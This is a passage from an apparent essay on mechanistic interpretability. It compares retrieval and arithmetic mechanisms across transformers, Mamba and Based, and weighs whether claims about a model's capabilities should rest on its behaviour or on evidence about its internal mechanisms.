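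Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models to look up a value from a list. Given the input "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer 3, because 3 followed C earlier. The letters are keys, the numbers are values, and the last C is the query. Transformers typically solve this with a procedure called induction. One layer copies information about each key to the value after it, so the 3 carries a record of the C. The next layer finds the value whose record matches the query.

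To test whether other architectures do the same, the team replaced the earlier C with a different key, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original activations at a single position, just before the second layer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in the largest models. The Based architecture combines short convolutions, which mix each token with a few before it, with a simplified form of attention.

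| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 100% | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| Key replaced | 4.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Activations restored at the value | 100% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| Activations restored at the query | 4.3% | 7.1% | 90.3% |

The transformer and Based store the key-value association at the value, as induction requires. In Mamba, the information has already reached the query by the end of the first layer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval, and at the level of whole layers it is a different mechanism from induction.

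They then looked inside Mamba's layers, which also contain a short convolution. In 9 of the 10 Mamba models that had learned the task to any extent, the convolution in the first layer moved information about the key to the next key (in the example, from C to F). The rest of the layer then retrieved the answer. They concluded that Mamba does use induction, because it associates and then retrieves in two steps. *Towards Universality* (2024) had also found an induction circuit in Mamba similar to the transformer's.

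The team had to divide Mamba into finer parts to find the match. They also described the procedure more coarsely, which is a familiar way to make two mechanisms match. They no longer required the association to be stored at the value or to take a layer of its own. Dropping these requirements makes the later success less convincing, as loosening an alignment map would. But the claim could still have failed, because restoring the convolution's output might have had no effect at any position.

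Whether a finding carries over from one model to another depends on how specific it is. Mamba and Based both failed at this task when the team removed their short convolutions, which the transformer doesn't have. On a similar task in which keys and values weren't always adjacent, Mamba could learn without short convolutions, and it then stored the association at the value, as a transformer does. A claim that Mamba needs short convolutions to look things up therefore has to specify the task.

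Bick and colleagues studied larger models trained on ordinary text and found that transformers and state-space models both answer multiple-choice questions with "gather" and "aggregate" heads. They also use "head" for the comparable parts of a state-space model. A gather head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an aggregate head combines these summaries to pick a letter. In a shortened Llama-3.1-8B, disabling one such head lowered the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while knowledge scores stayed at 39%.

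Bick and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Arora's results to the difference between small models on artificial tasks and large models on real text. The level of description probably matters too, since Arora's team also found two steps when it looked inside the layers. Of Bick's state-space models, Llamba-8B is weaker evidence of convergence than Falcon-Mamba-7B. Its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have inherited the shared mechanism. Kim raised the same objection to comparing the brains of related species.

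Models that use the same mechanism may still perform differently. The state-space models spread their attention-like weights more smoothly over the tokens and needed more heads to do the same job. Replacing just one of these heads with an attention head improved a state-space model's retrieval. The researchers used the coarse description of the mechanism to decide which head to replace, and the finer difference in how the weights are spread explained why the replacement helped.

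Some transformer mechanisms may have no close counterpart in a recurrent network. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that transformers trained to count objects recompute the count at each step instead of keeping a running total. Changing a stored total would therefore affect a network that keeps one, but could not be done in these transformers.

Transferring findings between models doesn't always require matching parts. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a mapping that uses a circuit in one language model to predict which components make up the circuit in another. This can save the work of searching the second model from scratch, although locating the circuit doesn't show what it does.

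### How finely to divide the function

The comparisons so far have fixed the tasks and varied only how the mechanism is described. The function can also be described more coarsely or more finely. Bechtel and Mundale made this point about hunger, and it applies within a single language model.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does the same with weekdays and hours. Although the model represents months in a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving six places around that circle, which would be similar to how the Clock adds modulo 12.

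The team identified 28 neurons in one layer that do most of the adding in ordinary sums. Almost all the neurons important for months, weekdays and hours were among them. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%.

They also copied the activations for the sum in "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114). These two answers made up more than 60% of the results for months, and the model never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in this test, whereas a mechanism that added modulo 12 from the start would have merged them.

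We could say that the model has one capability, adding, which it uses in four tasks. The same neurons matter in all four, which fits the claim that findings about one task carry over to the others. But sharing a capability doesn't imply equal scores. For steps no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. It also failed at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24, so calling the shared capability "modular arithmetic" would lead us to predict the wrong behaviour.

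The difference comes partly from converting the sum into an answer. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, its activations still yielded the right sum in 63% of the tests. It had added 20 and 10 correctly and then failed to turn 30 into June. Repairing the neurons that add wouldn't fix this mistake. For someone repairing the model, adding and converting are two capabilities, although ordinary users would see only one.

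The shared part also looks less uniform when examined in more detail. Each of these neurons multiplies two readings of its input. On months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 took one of the two numbers from each reading, while on ordinary sums every neuron mixed both numbers in both readings. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't analyse how it converts sums, so it is unclear whether other models divide the work this way.

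Arithmetic as a whole also doesn't seem to be one capability. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition and subtraction. In one layer, the 100 neurons most closely associated with each operation overlapped by 17% for the units digit and 2% for the tens digit. The two operations could still use similar procedures in different neurons, but editing particular neurons to improve addition might not improve subtraction.

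### Behaviour or mechanism

One view is that we should describe capabilities at the coarsest level that predicts behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to this. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern of performance over groups of test items that share specified conditions. A benchmark score averages over many such groups, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. On this view, we can tell from behaviour alone that the two kinds of sorting network share the capability of sorting 16 random numbers but not that of sorting long lists.

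Behavioural evidence can also be much more detailed than a score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts from tests that models have largely mastered still contain information about differences in the models' abilities. In some subjects, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. Researchers may therefore be able to distinguish two models with nearly perfect scores without access to their activations.

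The opposing view is that capability claims should wait for evidence about mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give a reason for it in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. Suppose a model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, and a doctor consults it about an unusual case. The doctor needs to know how it performs on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the patient's disease, which the doctor is still trying to find. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something that persists inside the model from case to case can justify trusting it on a new one.

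The sorting networks support part of this argument. The team found the trouble with consecutive numbers by studying how the networks sort, and random tests at the training length would never have revealed it. But the mechanism alone didn't determine how a network would behave. Two-stage networks coped better with long inputs when sorting, though not when finding the smallest number, and the team had to run the networks on longer lists in both tasks to find this out.

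Researchers who wait for evidence about the mechanism must also choose a level of description. Arora and colleagues, for example, could have stopped at the level of layers and reported that Mamba doesn't use induction. Queloz and Beckmann say that language models often contain several mechanisms for one task, which can replace or override one another. They therefore ask for a sound mechanism that the model reliably uses and that controls the output. The last condition matters because Llama can compute the right sum with its adding neurons and still name the wrong month.

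For claims about scores or behaviour, the first view seems right. Such a claim can be true whatever the mechanism, and requiring researchers to trace a circuit first would rule out nearly everything people now say about large models. The claim must still specify which inputs it covers, and evidence about mechanism is often the best way to find inputs worth testing. Claims about computing resources need either measurements at several sizes or a proof, because equal performance at one size is weak evidence of equal performance at the next.

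Behaviour alone can't support a claim that findings about one architecture carry over to another. In Arora's experiment, the transformer and Based both looked up values almost perfectly. Both stored the association at the value, so a researcher could expect an intervention there to work in either one. But removing the short convolutions would disable Based and leave the transformer unchanged.
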